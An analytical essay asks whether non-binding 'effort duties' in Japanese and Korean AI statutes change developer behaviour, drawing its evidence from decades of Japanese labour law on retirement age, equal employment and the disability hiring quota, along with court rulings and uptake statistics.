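# Do best-efforts duties in AI safety law change developer behavior?

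## What an effort duty is and how its effect can be measured

An effort duty is a statutory duty to try to do something, with no penalty for failing. Japanese lawyers call it *doryoku gimu*, and Korean lawyers call it *noryeok uimu*. Legislators in both countries have used such duties for decades, notably in employment law, and both countries now have one in an AI statute. Under Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, a company that uses AI in its business "is to endeavor" to become more efficient by doing so, and "must cooperate" with government measures (government translation in Japanese Law Translation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025). Under Article 35 of Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, a company that offers high-impact AI "shall endeavor to assess" its effect on people's fundamental rights in advance (as worded in Sangchul Park, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating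 in Seoul*, 2026). High-impact AI means systems for uses such as hiring, lending or medical devices.

A company that ignores either sentence pays no fine for it. Both statutes are too new for their own record to show whether these sentences change how AI developers behave. Employers in Japan and Korea have had effort duties for much longer, so much of the evidence comes from what they did or put off doing.

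### What sets it apart from other duties

An effort duty is usually recognisable by its verb. Japanese drafters write *tsutomenakereba naranai* ("must endeavor") or *tsutomeru mono to suru* ("is to endeavor"); the Korean equivalent is *noryeokhayeoya handa* ("shall endeavor"). In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, Seung Yub Yang (양, 2025) calls the Korean AI statute's impact assessment an "effort provision".

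An effort duty lacks the legal consequences of an ordinary binding duty, as the University of Tokyo labour lawyer Takashi Araki (荒木, 2004) explains in *労働立法における努力義務規定の機能* ("The function of effort-duty provisions in labour legislation"). Criminal penalties or inspectors back an ordinary duty, and the courts treat a contract term that breaks it as void and an act that breaks it as a wrong for which the victim can claim damages. With an effort duty, the legislator relies on employers to comply by choice, although a ministry may press them hard through administrative guidance, the non-binding requests, advice and recommendations that Japanese officials use to steer firms. It is also hard to say when someone has failed to endeavor, so officials tend to write guidelines that describe what counts as trying.

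The wording of a provision does not by itself determine whether it creates an effort duty. Under Japan's Labour Standards Act, employers must avoid treating workers badly for taking paid leave. The provision does not contain the word "endeavor", but Japan's Supreme Court held in 1993 that it was an effort duty, as Araki notes.

That decision is relevant to a duty to cooperate, which obliges a company to go along with government measures. Such a duty can be worded as mandatory yet carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act uses the word "must", but according to the legal guide Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, it "does not prescribe penalties". Unlike some effort duties, a duty to cooperate is also open-ended, because the company learns what it has to do only when the government adopts a measure.

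A best-efforts clause in a contract is a binding duty, though it sounds like the closest parallel to an effort duty in AI safety law. One party promises its best efforts to another, who can sue for damages if the effort falls short. Courts therefore do judge effort when they have a contract to interpret and a claimant who has suffered a loss.

Voluntary commitments are not backed by statute. In AI, the main examples are frontier safety commitments, in which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publicly promise to assess and limit severe risks. A developer can choose not to sign and can rewrite its promise after signing, but it cannot opt out of an effort duty or edit it, even if it can ignore the duty without penalty.

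Statutes of this kind also exist outside East Asia. *Reform without Change*, Fabiana Marinaro's 2016 study of Japanese employment law, cites the legal sociologist Roger Cotterrell, who calls them "educative legislation" and gives Britain's Race Relations Act 1965 as an example.

### Abstract and concrete duties

Araki divides effort duties into two types, and the difference matters when judging whether they work. An abstract effort duty states an ideal. For example, under Article 1(2) of the Labour Standards Act of 1947, workers and employers must endeavor to improve working conditions beyond the legal minimum. Nobody expected a ministry to decide how much improvement was enough or to take action against employers who fell short.

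A concrete effort duty is a duty to try to do a specific act that legislators could have made compulsory but did not. Araki's examples include the 1986 statute on older workers, under which an employer that set a compulsory retirement age had to try not to set it below 60. This duty applied to the same employers that a binding rule would have covered.

A rough way to tell concrete effort duties from abstract ones is to delete "endeavor" and see whether a workable rule remains. "Employers must not set a retirement age below 60" is workable, unlike "Employers and workers must improve working conditions", and Japan's parliament, the Diet, enacted roughly that retirement rule in 1994. By the same test, Korea's duty to attempt an impact assessment is concrete, while the Japanese duty to become more efficient through AI is abstract and has little to do with safety.

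In a shorter article of April 2004, *努力義務規定にはいかなる意義があるのか* (荒木, 2004), Araki called the concrete type of effort duty "transitional" because so many such duties had later become binding. By December he had dropped the term, reasoning that when a political compromise ends in an effort duty, nothing guarantees that a binding rule will follow, and only hindsight shows which duties were transitional. The correction is useful because anyone who studies only the duties that went through hardening, the conversion into a binding duty, will get too favorable a picture of effort duties.

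### Why legislators choose the form

Deadlock is the most common reason for adopting an effort duty. Before a Japanese employment bill reaches the Diet, union and employer representatives negotiate it in an advisory council (*shingikai*) at the labour ministry, with the government side mediating. Marinaro writes that when the unions insist on a ban and the employers on no rule at all, they often compromise on an effort duty. The labour policy scholar Keiichirō Hamaguchi, whom Araki cites, described the 1986 retirement provision as a piece of legal craft that barely balanced the unions' demand for an obligation against the employers' refusal to accept one.

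The second reason is to allow gradual adjustment. A compulsory rule that conflicts with long-standing practice may disrupt the workplace or be ignored, so legislators start with an effort duty, which gives firms time to change their habits and managers time to change their views. Araki thinks that in Japan's legal culture, lawmakers generally find it intolerable for a binding rule to become a dead letter and prefer to wait until most people can follow it.

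An effort duty can also serve as a trial for a binding rule. Legislators introduce the norm as a duty to make an effort, periodically check how well firms have adopted it, and make it binding when the time seems right. Employers know this, and Araki argues that they prepare for the binding rule they expect. He doubts that this expectation alone would change many employers' behavior. In the cases he reviewed, ministries also issued guidelines and recommendations, offered subsidies, and sometimes published the names of firms that did not follow a recommendation or order. Marinaro sees a drawback in the waiting period, because employers can use it to find ways around the norm while the workers it is meant to help have very little basis for a lawsuit.

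The gradualist argument deserves some suspicion, because an official would also use it to defend a compromise. Ryōko Akamatsu, the official responsible for drafting the 1985 equal employment law, argued in a commentary that year that effort duties on hiring and promotion were the most suitable way to bring in equality step by step. In a 2003 memoir, she called the outcome a great pity and, in a phrase that both of Araki's articles quote, an "unavoidable compromise" to get the bill passed.

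Frank Upham, an American scholar of Japanese law, offered a less charitable explanation in 1987. According to Marinaro, Upham argued that governing elites used hortatory rules deliberately. Because these rules gave citizens no grounds to sue, they kept social conflict out of the courts, preserved an image of Japan as a harmonious society, and left the elites in control of how fast society changed.

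Marinaro tested this against interviews in Japan in late 2013, mostly with senior professors of labour law, who gave a more mundane explanation. Hiroya Nakakubo of Hitotsubashi University told her that employers would have opposed fines for breaking the equal employment law and that the council process "doesn't allow for the implementation of drastic legislation". Another professor, Kamata, who chaired a study group on the reform of agency work, thought that drafters had softened the obligation to get new rules into the system at all. Marinaro concluded that effort duties were a by-product of two constraints: the councils could not agree, and reformers had to fit their rules around the personnel practices of large Japanese firms. Her interviewees saw effort duties as the only compromise available, and few thought they were a good way to produce change.

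This evidence does not fully refute Upham. People so close to the process know how drafts fail, but they were speaking almost thirty years after the 1985 law, and insiders are unlikely to describe their own institutions as instruments of elite control. Akamatsu's memoir is better evidence for compromise, since she was there. So is Hamaguchi's view, which Araki also reports, that the unions' fight to keep special protections for women weakened the law even more than employer resistance did. Other details fit the compromise account less well. Araki records that the rules on job assignment and promotion were still to be compulsory up to the council's recommendation of 26 March 1984 but had become effort duties in the outline bill of 19 April, so that bargain was struck after the council had reported. One of Marinaro's interviewees, an unnamed professor, also dismissed administrative guidance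 as a tool bureaucrats use to keep their influence, which is close to Upham's view.

On balance, the compromise account seems to better explain why effort duties get enacted. It explains less well why some of them stay soft for so long, and Upham's question about who gains from that delay is still fair.

### Three tests of effect

The motive behind an effort duty does not determine its effect, as Upham's change of mind illustrates. He had thought the 1985 law so weak that, on a narrow definition, it was hardly law. Araki recounts that in 1987, after watching the law in operation, Upham reported a very large impact, including more openings for women with four-year degrees. He attributed his earlier view to thinking like an American lawyer. Marinaro's interviewees were also divided. A practising employment lawyer told her that effort duties had "no effectiveness whatsoever", while Kamata believed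 that Japanese employers feel bound to follow official guidance and dread seeing their names in the newspaper. Because opinions differ this much, the effect needs to be measured, mainly with three tests.

One way to measure an effort duty's effect is to check whether uptake rose. Uptake is the share of those under the duty who do what it calls for, whatever their reason. The figure depends on who is counted. For retirement at 60, Araki gives 67.9% of firms in 1993 in one article and about 90% in 1994 in the other. Most of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of all firms surveyed, while the second is a share of firms with a uniform retirement age.

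**Did the practice spread faster than before the duty?** Many practices were already spreading when legislators took them up, so only the rise above the earlier trend can be credited to the duty. This comparison can overstate the duty's effect if something else speeds uptake at the same time. For example, employment of disabled people grew under an effort duty of 1960, but Araki reports that the labour shortage of the boom years probably had a lot to do with it. The comparison can also understate the effect, because uptake must slow once nearly everyone has adopted a practice, and a duty that keeps it rising at the old pace will appear to have done nothing.

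**Did the underlying conduct change?** In formal compliance, a firm adopts the rule or document that officials want, but the conduct it was meant to change stays much the same. Kazuo Sugeno, then president of the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, told Marinaro that firms did in theory make efforts to stop discriminating against women, but "the reality was far from changing".

A duty can have high uptake and no effect. Suppose 200 companies sell AI systems for hiring, and legislators give them an effort duty to write an impact assessment before each launch.

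| | Four years before the duty | Year the duty begins | Four years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that write assessments | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Companies that changed or dropped a product because of one | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

Uptake rose by 20 percentage points in the four years before the duty began and by 20 in the four years after, so it would have reached the same 80% if the old trend had continued. A minister could truthfully announce that four companies in five now comply and that the number has doubled in eight years, but those figures would not show that the duty had an effect. In the bottom row, twenty companies acted on their assessments at the start and twenty at the end. Because more companies now carry out assessments, the share of them that act on what they find has fallen from one in four to one in eight.

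Changing one number would change the conclusion. If uptake had reached 95%, the duty would have raised it 15 points above the trend, and with the bottom row unchanged, all of that gain would be formal compliance. If uptake stood at 80%, as in the table, but would have stalled at 65% without the duty, then the duty would account for 15 of the last 20 points. A before-and-after comparison would miss all 15, and a researcher would need figures for similar companies not subject to the duty to detect them.

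## What courts and ministries can do with an effort duty

Japanese workers who went to court over a neglected effort duty nearly always lost. But the same provision gave ministry officials grounds to approach an employer, and some statutes let them order a plan or publish the employer's name.

### Why claims usually fail

A claimant has to show that the employer did not try, and effort is much harder to observe than results. Anyone can read a retirement age of 55 in a company's work rules, but a company that has held a few meetings about raising the age can say it is trying.

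An effort duty by itself gives a worker no claim, even if the employer did nothing to comply. But in her 1985 commentary on the equal employment law, which Araki cites, Akamatsu wrote that an effort duty does not displace Article 90 of Japan's Civil Code, which voids any legal act that offends public order and good morals. A court could therefore still strike down especially unfair treatment or award damages for it. Sugeno suggested in the same year that once official guidelines had become established in society, judges might use them to decide what public order required. Claimants therefore tended to argue that an employer who ignored an effort duty had offended public order.

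In 1993 the Aomori District Court rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the 1986 duty on retirement ages was strict and that breaching it automatically offended public order. The dispute was about whether Aomori Broadcasting could keep a retirement age of 55 while it phased in retirement at 60, a scheme that Nobuyoshi Shimada examined in an expert opinion for the case. The court listed the powers that the statute gave the labour minister, including the power to publish names, and concluded that the duty was only a basis for officials to act and had no direct effect between employer and worker.

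RF Radio Japan employed a woman as an announcer from 1958 until February 1990, when it retired her on her 55th birthday. She asked the Tokyo District Court to recognise her job and pay until she was 60. Much of the argument was about how common a retirement age of 60 was. She cited a union survey in which 56 of 79 broadcasters had one. The station cited an industry survey and counted 84 of 158 broadcasters that did not yet have one in practice, including 28 that were still phasing it in. The station also argued that it had lost money in the mid-1980s and that its workforce had shrunk from 160 to 90 in three years.

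She lost in 1994. Araki reports that the court accepted that the station had not done enough to meet its effort duty, but held that retirement at 55 did not violate public order as things stood in February 1990. The Tokyo High Court agreed in 1996, and another case against the same station ended the same way in 2000. The difficulty of proving a lack of effort therefore did not defeat the 1994 claim.

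A case against Sanyo Electric tested the argument under conditions very favorable to the claimant. The Diet had voted in 1994 to ban retirement ages below 60, starting in April 1998. In December 1997, the court still found it hard to say that public order guaranteed work until 60.

The Tokyo District Court also distinguished sharply between an effort duty and a ban in its 2002 Nomura Securities ruling. The firm had long managed men and women on separate career tracks. The court found that this unequal treatment had continued, but held that it did not offend public order while the equal employment law imposed only an effort duty. The court held the same treatment unlawful from 1 April 1999, when a ban replaced that duty. In December 2004 the Nagoya District Court awarded 5.5 million yen, with interest from 1 April 1999, to an employee who had sued over promotion.

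An effort duty could even help the employer. Araki cites rulings from 1986 and 1990 in which judges were asked whether unequal treatment of women offended public order. They decided that it did not, pointing out that the Diet had gone no further than an effort duty. The provision gave judges evidence that legislators had considered a ban and decided against it, when they would otherwise have had only the general idea of public order to apply.

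### The Showa Shell exception

In 2007 the Tokyo High Court gave the duty more weight. The plaintiff joined Showa Oil in 1951 and worked as a typist for over twenty years. In January 1985 the company merged with Shell Sekiyu to form Showa Shell, and management moved the staff to a new scale of grades that determined pay. She had been in the old grade D2 for about thirty years, whereas most men with the same schooling left it after three or four. Assuming the company converted grades in rank order, all 289 men in D2 went to the new grade G1, while she went to G3, two grades lower. A year later the company raised her to G2, where she stayed until she retired in 1992.

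The court found that the regrading at the merger violated an ordinary binding duty, the Labour Standards Act's ban on sex discrimination in wages. It dealt separately with the company's later failure to promote her. Promotion fell under Article 8 of the equal employment law, which at the time required employers only to endeavor to treat women equally.

The judges reasoned that an employer did not commit a wrong merely because it had not yet achieved equal treatment. But that article imposed a legal duty to make an effort, and they considered it more than an exhortation because the labour minister could demand reports and issue advice, guidance or recommendations. An employer therefore acted against the article's purpose if it made no effort at all and actively maintained unequal treatment, or if it widened the gap. A judge could consider that purpose when deciding whether the employer had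 committed a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages.

The proof came from a one-page table that the personnel department had given managers in August 1992. It listed the usual number of years in each grade, with a slower schedule for "assistant" staff. Men's actual promotions roughly matched the faster schedule, while women's matched the slower one or lagged behind it. The company said that the table summarised a sample survey and was meant to warn managers against promoting by seniority. The judges did not believe this, because the company could produce no survey records and the table showed waits of eight or nine years in a grading system that was only seven years old. The company also produced no evidence that it had tried to treat women equally or that any obstacle had got in the way.

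The court gave the company time to adjust, treating the lack of promotion as unlawful only from 1 January 1988, 21 months after the law took effect. The judges reasoned that a large firm would know about the new law but would also need longer to revise its rules. They awarded her about 20.5 million yen, less than half of what the lower court had given her. The judges treated the regrading and the missed promotions as one continuous tort and never divided the damages between them, so the award cannot all be attributed to the breach of the effort duty. The regrading alone would have entitled her to grade G1. The effort duty supported the two further promotions that the court assumed when it calculated her lost pay and pension.

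The Tokyo and Aomori courts both considered the powers that a statute gave the labour minister, and drew opposite conclusions. The Aomori court took them as evidence that enforcement was a matter for officials, not judges, while the Tokyo court took them as evidence that legislators had meant the duty to have some effect. Both readings are defensible, but the Tokyo one is narrow. It applies to an employer that did nothing and kept a discriminatory system running, but a company with even a thin record of trying would probably escape liability. The Tokyo ruling also came eight years after a ban had replaced the effort duty, too late to influence how employers behaved under it.

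### The administrative ladder

Officials can act without a lawsuit or an injured party. According to Akamatsu's commentary, if an employer was not meeting the purpose of an effort duty, the minister or a local office could ask for a correction. Araki treats providing a basis for such administrative guidance as the duty's main legal function. Officials' tools are increasingly forceful, although few statutes include all of them.

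1. The ministry writes guidelines that turn the duty into specific acts. In 1986, for example, it asked employers not to shut women out of recruitment and not to require that female applicants be unmarried or live at home.
2. Officials give an employer advice or guidance on how to meet the guidelines.
3. If that fails, they issue a formal recommendation. The 1986 statute on older workers also had a milder opening move, in which the minister "requested" a higher retirement age.
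4. Officials order the employer to draw up a plan for reaching the target, and can recommend changes if the plan is poor.
5. If the employer still refuses without good reason, the minister publishes its name.

Each step is a little more uncomfortable for the employer, but even the order concerns a plan rather than the result. Ministries also offered money. Under the statute on older workers, for instance, an employer could collect a bonus if at least 3% of its workforce was aged 60 or over.

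A ministry can also set the standard low, because the guidelines decide what counts as trying. Marinaro notes that under the equal employment guidelines, equal opportunity meant little more than not excluding women. An employer could set a quota for female recruits, or advertise only part-time jobs to women, and still meet that standard.

The equal employment law of 1985 lacked stronger enforcement powers. Officials could advise, guide and recommend, and a panel could mediate, but only if both sides agreed and never in a dispute over recruitment. As a result, the panels handled almost no cases. The 1997 amendment allowed officials to publish the names of noncompliant employers and turned the effort duties into bans.

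The statute on older workers provided more enforcement steps, and the RF Radio Japan case offers some evidence of how an employer close to the last of them behaved. According to the plaintiff, the local employment office had pressed the station to raise its retirement age, and the station had replied that it could not. She also quoted a former director's testimony that the station was prepared for the ministry to publish its name, because the business had to take such risks to survive. The statute allowed for hardship, and the minister would not make even a request to an employer that had lost money two years in a row and had hired nobody. The two sides disagreed about whether the station qualified. Either way, an employer that saw the higher retirement age as a threat to its existence had little reason to give in to bad publicity.

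### The disability quota, 1960–1976

Japan's employment quota for disabled people is the longest test of the ladder in Araki's account, and yearly figures are available for it. A 1960 statute required public bodies to draw up plans for hiring people with physical disabilities. Private employers only had to make an effort to meet a quota, which the ministry set at 1.1% of the workforce for manual worksites and 1.3% for offices. In 1968 the ministry set the quota at 1.3% for all ordinary private employers.

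The head of a local employment office could order an employer below the quota to draw up a hiring plan, and officials actively used this power. In fiscal 1974 the ministry decided to give newspapers the names of establishments with 300 or more regular workers that missed the quota. On 25 December 1975 it published the names of 115 large establishments with especially low rates. The Diet did not add the power to publish names to the statute until the following year. Meanwhile, the government offered employers subsidies, special loans and tax breaks, and ran a placement service that matched disabled applicants with jobs.

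The share of disabled workers in private establishments rose from 0.78% in 1961 to 1.36% in 1975, but the increase came in bursts.

| Period | Employment rate | Change in percentage points | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1964 | 0.78% to 1.10% | +0.32 | First years of the quota |
| 1964–1968 | 1.10% to 1.14% | +0.04 | Quota unchanged until 1968 |
| 1968–1969 | 1.14% to 1.25% | +0.11 | Higher quota for manual worksites |
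| 1969–1974 | 1.25% to 1.30% | +0.05 | End of the economic boom in 1973 |
| 1974–1975 | 1.30% to 1.36% | +0.06 | Decision to publish names |

More than half of the increase came in the first three years. The new duty may have persuaded the most willing employers first, or the increase may have continued a trend that was already under way. The series starts after the statute took effect, so it has no earlier data for comparison.

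The main rival explanation is the labour shortage of the boom years, which gave employers reason to hire people they had previously turned away. The legislators of 1976 evidently took this explanation seriously, since one of their reasons for a stronger law was that progress would be harder in the slow growth after the 1973 oil shock.

But the shortage does not explain the timing very well. The rate barely moved between 1964 and 1968, although the boom continued, then jumped the year after the ministry raised the quota. Araki attributes the jump to the higher quota. This is the best evidence in the series that the duty itself had an effect, but it is a single year's rise of about one worker in every nine hundred.

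The last increase is harder to interpret. It came after the boom, which makes the labour shortage a less likely cause. The ministry was threatening to publish names at the time but did not do so until the end of December 1975, so the threat is a more likely cause than the publication. The rate could also have risen without any new hiring, if employers cut other jobs in the downturn and kept their disabled workers.

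By 1975, after fifteen years of an effort duty, the overall rate of 1.36% was above the 1.3% quota, but about a third of establishments still missed it, and large ones did particularly badly. Employers that had gone well beyond the quota made up for others that had done little.

In 1976 the Diet made the quota binding and raised it to 1.5%. The labour ministry had worried that a compulsory quota might infringe the constitutional freedom to run a business, but concluded that it would not if no criminal penalty enforced it. The Diet instead chose a levy, under which employers below the quota paid into a fund that gave money to employers above it. The ministry insisted that the levy was a way of sharing costs rather than a tax or a fine, because employers that hired too few disabled people saved money at the expense of those that hired more. Araki observes that it nevertheless worked as an economic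 sanction. Officials also no longer had to judge employers' efforts, since they only had to count workers and send a bill.

### The dispute over administrative guidance

Araki regards the disability quota, the equal employment law and the retirement rules as a case for administrative guidance. He thinks gradually rising pressure and financial incentives together changed what employers considered normal. Part of his evidence is that the equal employment bill had split the country in 1985, but nobody formally argued against the government's 1997 proposal to turn the law's effort duties into bans. Araki admits that the same reform abolished special limits on women's overtime and night work. Employers had long objected to those limits, so they gained something from the reform.

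Kamata, who thinks Japanese employers dread bad publicity, agrees. Other scholars, including Yūichirō Mizumachi, are doubtful, and some would rather give workers rights they can enforce themselves. Marinaro reports that supporters of Japan's Labour Contract Act of 2007 welcomed it as a step away from "rule by bureaucrats", but she notes that it mostly wrote down rights the courts had already recognised.

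The Showa Shell case gives the doubters some support. Before suing, the plaintiff tried two conciliation services run by the Tokyo metropolitan government. The first gave up in August 1992, and the second failed in December 1993 after the company refused to hand over the documents she asked for. Both services depended on the employer's cooperation and could do nothing without it. The plaintiff obtained the personnel table only after she had gone to court. However, the conciliators were not labour ministry officials, and one company's refusal does not show that guidance fails in general.

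Settling the matter would require comparing employers that officials pressed with similar employers they left alone, and neither side has that comparison. Araki relies mostly on national trends, which reflect subsidies, a changing labour market and shifts in public opinion as well as guidance. The doubters can point to employers that held out, but those are the employers most likely to appear in court records. A reasonable reading is that guidance changed the behaviour of employers that were undecided or cared about their reputation, and had much less effect on those with a strong interest in refusing.

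Araki himself also raises an objection of principle. Many other countries regard unequal treatment by sex, disability or age as a violation of human rights, but an effort duty leaves it lawful while officials wait for attitudes to change. Guidance could be effective on average and still be the wrong tool for such a problem.

Araki thinks the hardest case arises when guidance has been exhausted and the practice still has not spread. He does not choose between the view that only a binding rule will work at that point and the view that legislators should not impose a rule that so many people are not ready to follow. The Diet made the disability quota binding while a third of establishments were still below the target.

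## Retirement at 60 in Japan and Korea

Japan and Korea each asked employers to try to set retirement at 60 or later, and each later required it. The two duties to try were worded almost identically but had very different results. By 1993, the year before the Diet voted to make the minimum mandatory, about two thirds of Japanese firms with 30 or more employees had a uniform retirement age of at least 60. In Korea, the average retirement age was still about 57 in 2015, more than two years after legislators passed a binding rule and shortly before it took effect.

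A retirement age here means the age at which a company requires its employees to leave. People can stop working or start drawing a pension at other ages, and the gaps between these ages explain much of what happened.

### How Japan got from 55 to 60

The Japanese practice of retiring staff at 55 goes back to a naval gunpowder works that adopted the rule in 1887, when average life expectancy was in the forties. Takeshi Yanagisawa (柳澤, 2016) traces its history in *高齢者雇用をめぐる法制度の現状と課題* ("The law on employing older people: present state and problems"). After the Second World War, companies revived the practice, this time to limit their wage bills without a conflict with the unions. Strong unions had won pay that rose with age and had made it hard to lay off the older workers, who cost the most.

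By 1971 Japanese men could expect to live past 70, and the public pension for company employees started at 60. Yet in 1968, 63.5% of firms with a uniform retirement age set it at 55 or below (Yutaka Asao [浅尾], Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, 2014, *日本における高年齢者雇用及び関連する諸制度の推移と課題*, "Older people's employment and related systems in Japan").

The Japanese government began with subsidies and targets. In 1973 it made later retirement a goal of national employment policy and began to subsidise employers that raised their retirement age to 56 or above. It initially paid 300,000 yen a year for each worker who stayed on past the old retirement age, until the first of them reached the new one. A company with ten workers over 55 that raised its retirement age from 55 to 60 could therefore collect 3 million yen that year. A later plan aimed to make retirement at 60 the norm by 1985.

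In 1985 the share of firms with a retirement age of 60 passed one half, counting only firms with a uniform retirement age. The Diet enacted the effort duty the following year, and the subsidy ended. Officials could now escalate from requests to orders to draw up a plan, then to recommendations, and finally to publishing firms' names. Firms could also receive new subsidies for employing people beyond 60. In 1989 the government set fiscal 1993 as the deadline for fully establishing retirement at 60.

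Asao regards this sequence as deliberate caution. Targets, persistent publicity and subsidies changed the practice first, and legislation came last. The duty's own effect is hard to see because legislators waited until half the firms concerned had adopted retirement at 60 before they asked the rest to try.

An earlier effort duty for older workers failed. From 1976, employers had to try to fill 6% of their jobs with people aged 55 or over. Officials could order them to draw up plans and could issue recommendations. Yanagisawa reports that people came to doubt the policy's effect and found flaws in its design, and the Diet abolished it in 1986. The retirement duty began that year with several of the same tools.

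In 1980, four opposition parties jointly proposed a binding rule that would have restricted mandatory retirement and forbidden employers from rejecting applicants aged 45 to 64 because of their age. The bill failed without serious debate.

### How fast firms moved

Araki gives the share of all firms with 30 or more employees that had a uniform retirement age of 60 or later. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

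| Period | Main policy | Share of firms | Rise per year | Remaining firms that moved each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | Subsidy, no duty | 23.8% to 38.9% | 3.0 points | 4.3% |
| 1985–1990 | Effort duty from 1986 | 38.9% to 52.3% | 2.7 points | 4.8% |
| 1990–1993 | Effort duty and 1993 deadline | 52.3% to 67.9% | 5.2 points | 12.4% |

The share of firms with a retirement age of 60 rose no faster in the first years of the duty than it had before. If the pace of the early 1980s had continued, the share would have been about 63% by 1993. It was actually about five points higher, and all of that difference arose after 1990.

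The last column adjusts for the shrinking number of firms that had not yet moved. By that measure, the duty's early years look slightly better than the years before it. The big change again came after 1990.

The figures for 1985–1990 may understate the duty's effect. The subsidy ended just as the duty began, so official pressure may have sustained a pace of change that would otherwise have slowed. The firms that found the change easy had probably already made it. The duty was also not in force at the start of the period.

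The figures for 1990–1993 may overstate the duty's effect. The period began near the peak of Japan's bubble economy, when many employers were short of workers and had reason to keep older staff regardless of the duty. Asao warns that the state of the economy strongly affected how firms responded to policy. Some employers may also have raised their retirement age early because they expected a ban on setting it below 60.

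Among official causes, the 1993 deadline fits the timing best, because the legal tools had been available since 1986. Araki's figures fit his view that pressure and incentives worked together, but only if the combination took about four years to show an effect. The figures cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the boom or the prospect of compulsion.

Firm size also mattered. By 1993, 89.0% of firms with 300 or more employees had adopted a retirement age of 60, so most of the firms that had not were smaller.

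Asao's figures for the same practice are much higher: 51.0% in 1985, 66.1% in 1990 and 91.2% in 1999. The main reason is again the denominator, since Asao leaves out firms without a uniform retirement age and Araki's series includes them. (Asao's figures are also for retirement at exactly 60, which makes them slightly lower than they would otherwise be.)

Asao's denominator is better for measuring uptake. The duty applied only to employers that set a retirement age, so a firm without one had nothing to change, yet it counts as a failure in Araki's series. The choice of denominator also affects the trend. Between 1985 and 1990, Asao's share rose by 3.0 percentage points a year and Araki's by 2.7, so the apparent slowdown after 1985 is too small to support a conclusion.

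### What workers gained

Retirement at 60 changed employment in practice. According to Asao's figures, regular employees made up 51.7% of working men aged 55 to 59 in 1987 and 60.0% in 1992. Part of that rise reflects a fall in self-employment, from 27.7% to 22.1% of the same group, but a rise is what one would expect if companies were keeping people on.

Around 1970, when retirement at 55 was normal, more than 90% of men aged 55 to 59 were already in the labour force. Companies often rehired their own retirees or found them jobs at affiliates. Most of the men affected by the later retirement age would therefore have kept working anyway, but it let more of them stay in their regular jobs for another five years.

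Firms recovered some of the cost by holding down older workers' pay. In 1976, the pay of a man who had joined a company straight from high school rose in almost a straight line until age 55. By 1981 it levelled off at around age 50, and in 1986 and 1991 it fell after 55. Among firms surveyed from 1980 to 1987 that had changed regular raises or general pay increases for older staff, about 70–80% had made the regular raises smaller and 20–30% had stopped them.

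Lowering older workers' pay did not evade the duty, which covered the retirement age but not pay. But it meant that these workers partly funded their own extra years of employment.

The ban on mandatory retirement below 60, which exempted a few jobs such as underground mining, required little of most employers when it took effect in 1998.

### The second round, to 65

In 1990, before it had finished the first round of legislation, the Diet began the next by enacting an effort duty for employers to rehire, until age 65, workers who reached retirement age and wanted to stay. An employer was excused if it could find no suitable work even after offering training and adapting the workplace, or if keeping the person on would be extremely difficult. In 2000 the Diet also allowed employers to meet the duty by raising their retirement age.

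A binding version followed in April 2006, requiring employers to raise the retirement age, abolish it or set up a scheme for continued employment. The required age rose in steps, from 62 in 2006 to 65 in 2013, to match the age at which men could draw the flat-rate part of their pension.

The new rule gave employers wide discretion. Until 2013 they could choose which workers to keep, using criteria agreed with the union or a staff representative. For the first few years they could write the criteria into company rules if talks failed. The law also set no particular wage for people who stayed on.

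Here too, the duty was binding only in a limited sense. Officials could advise, guide and recommend, and from 2013 they could publish the names of employers that ignored a recommendation. Yanagisawa notes that courts increasingly held that an employer's failure to set up any scheme did not entitle workers to get their jobs back. An employer that did set up a scheme could lose in court if it applied the scheme badly, as one did in the Supreme Court in 2012. Ignoring the law completely therefore carried less legal risk than trying to comply, since the employer risked little more than publicity. Yanagisawa calls this a structural weakness that needs urgent repair.

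In June 2015, 99.2% of firms complied on paper by having one of the three measures in place. Of those, 81.7% had chosen continued employment, while only 15.7% had raised the retirement age and 2.6% had abolished it. But everyone who wanted to work until at least 65 could do so at only about 70% of firms, partly because transitional rules still allowed some employers to select which workers to keep.

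Continued employment usually meant a new contract and lower pay. In Asao's figures for 2013, men with university degrees who had spent their whole careers at one company earned 541,400 yen a month at 59 and 369,500 yen at 61. For men with high-school diplomas, pay fell from 455,000 to 241,500 yen.

The kind of job also changed. Between 2002 and 2012, the share of working men aged 60 to 64 who were contract staff or *shokutaku* (mostly retirees on temporary terms) rose from 14.7% to 21.9%, while the share who were regular employees stayed at about 27%. Unlike the move to 60, which had extended regular careers, the move towards 65 mostly added a lower-paid job at the end of them.

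### Whether the 2006 rule raised employment

More Japanese men in their sixties kept working in these years, but the retirement rules were only one possible reason. *Social Security Programs and the Elderly Employment in Japan* (Oshio, Oishi and Shimizutani, 2018) links the recovery in employment among men aged 60 and over to pension reforms that had weakened the financial incentive to retire early. A study of the 2006 rule therefore has to separate its effect from that of the pension reforms.

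*The Effectiveness of Demand-Side Government Intervention to Promote Elderly Employment* (Kondo and Shigeoka, 2017) estimates the rule's effect by comparing men born in 1945, who turned 60 just before it took effect, with men born in 1946, who turned 60 in its first year. Both groups had the same pension age. The younger men were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be salaried workers at 60, and 3.2 points more likely at 61. The effect was concentrated in large firms, which had previously enforced mandatory retirement more strictly.

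This is the cleanest estimate for either country. Since 1990, employers had been under an effort duty to rehire the men born in 1945, so the comparison measures roughly what making that duty binding added after sixteen years.

The binding rule added two or three workers in every hundred. This could mean that the effort duty had already persuaded most of the employers that were open to persuasion, but it could equally mean that the binding rule was weak. It is not possible to tell which from this estimate, because it includes no cohort that faced neither duty.

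*Did Government Intervention on Firm's Employment Policies Have an Effect ...* (Nishimura, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion. The study used a survey that followed the same people from year to year and compared those born in 1941–1945 with those born in 1946–1950. Among men who had been employees before 60, the younger group was 32 percentage points more likely to work after 60. When Nishimura controlled for lasting differences between individuals, the estimate fell to 16 points and was no longer statistically significant.

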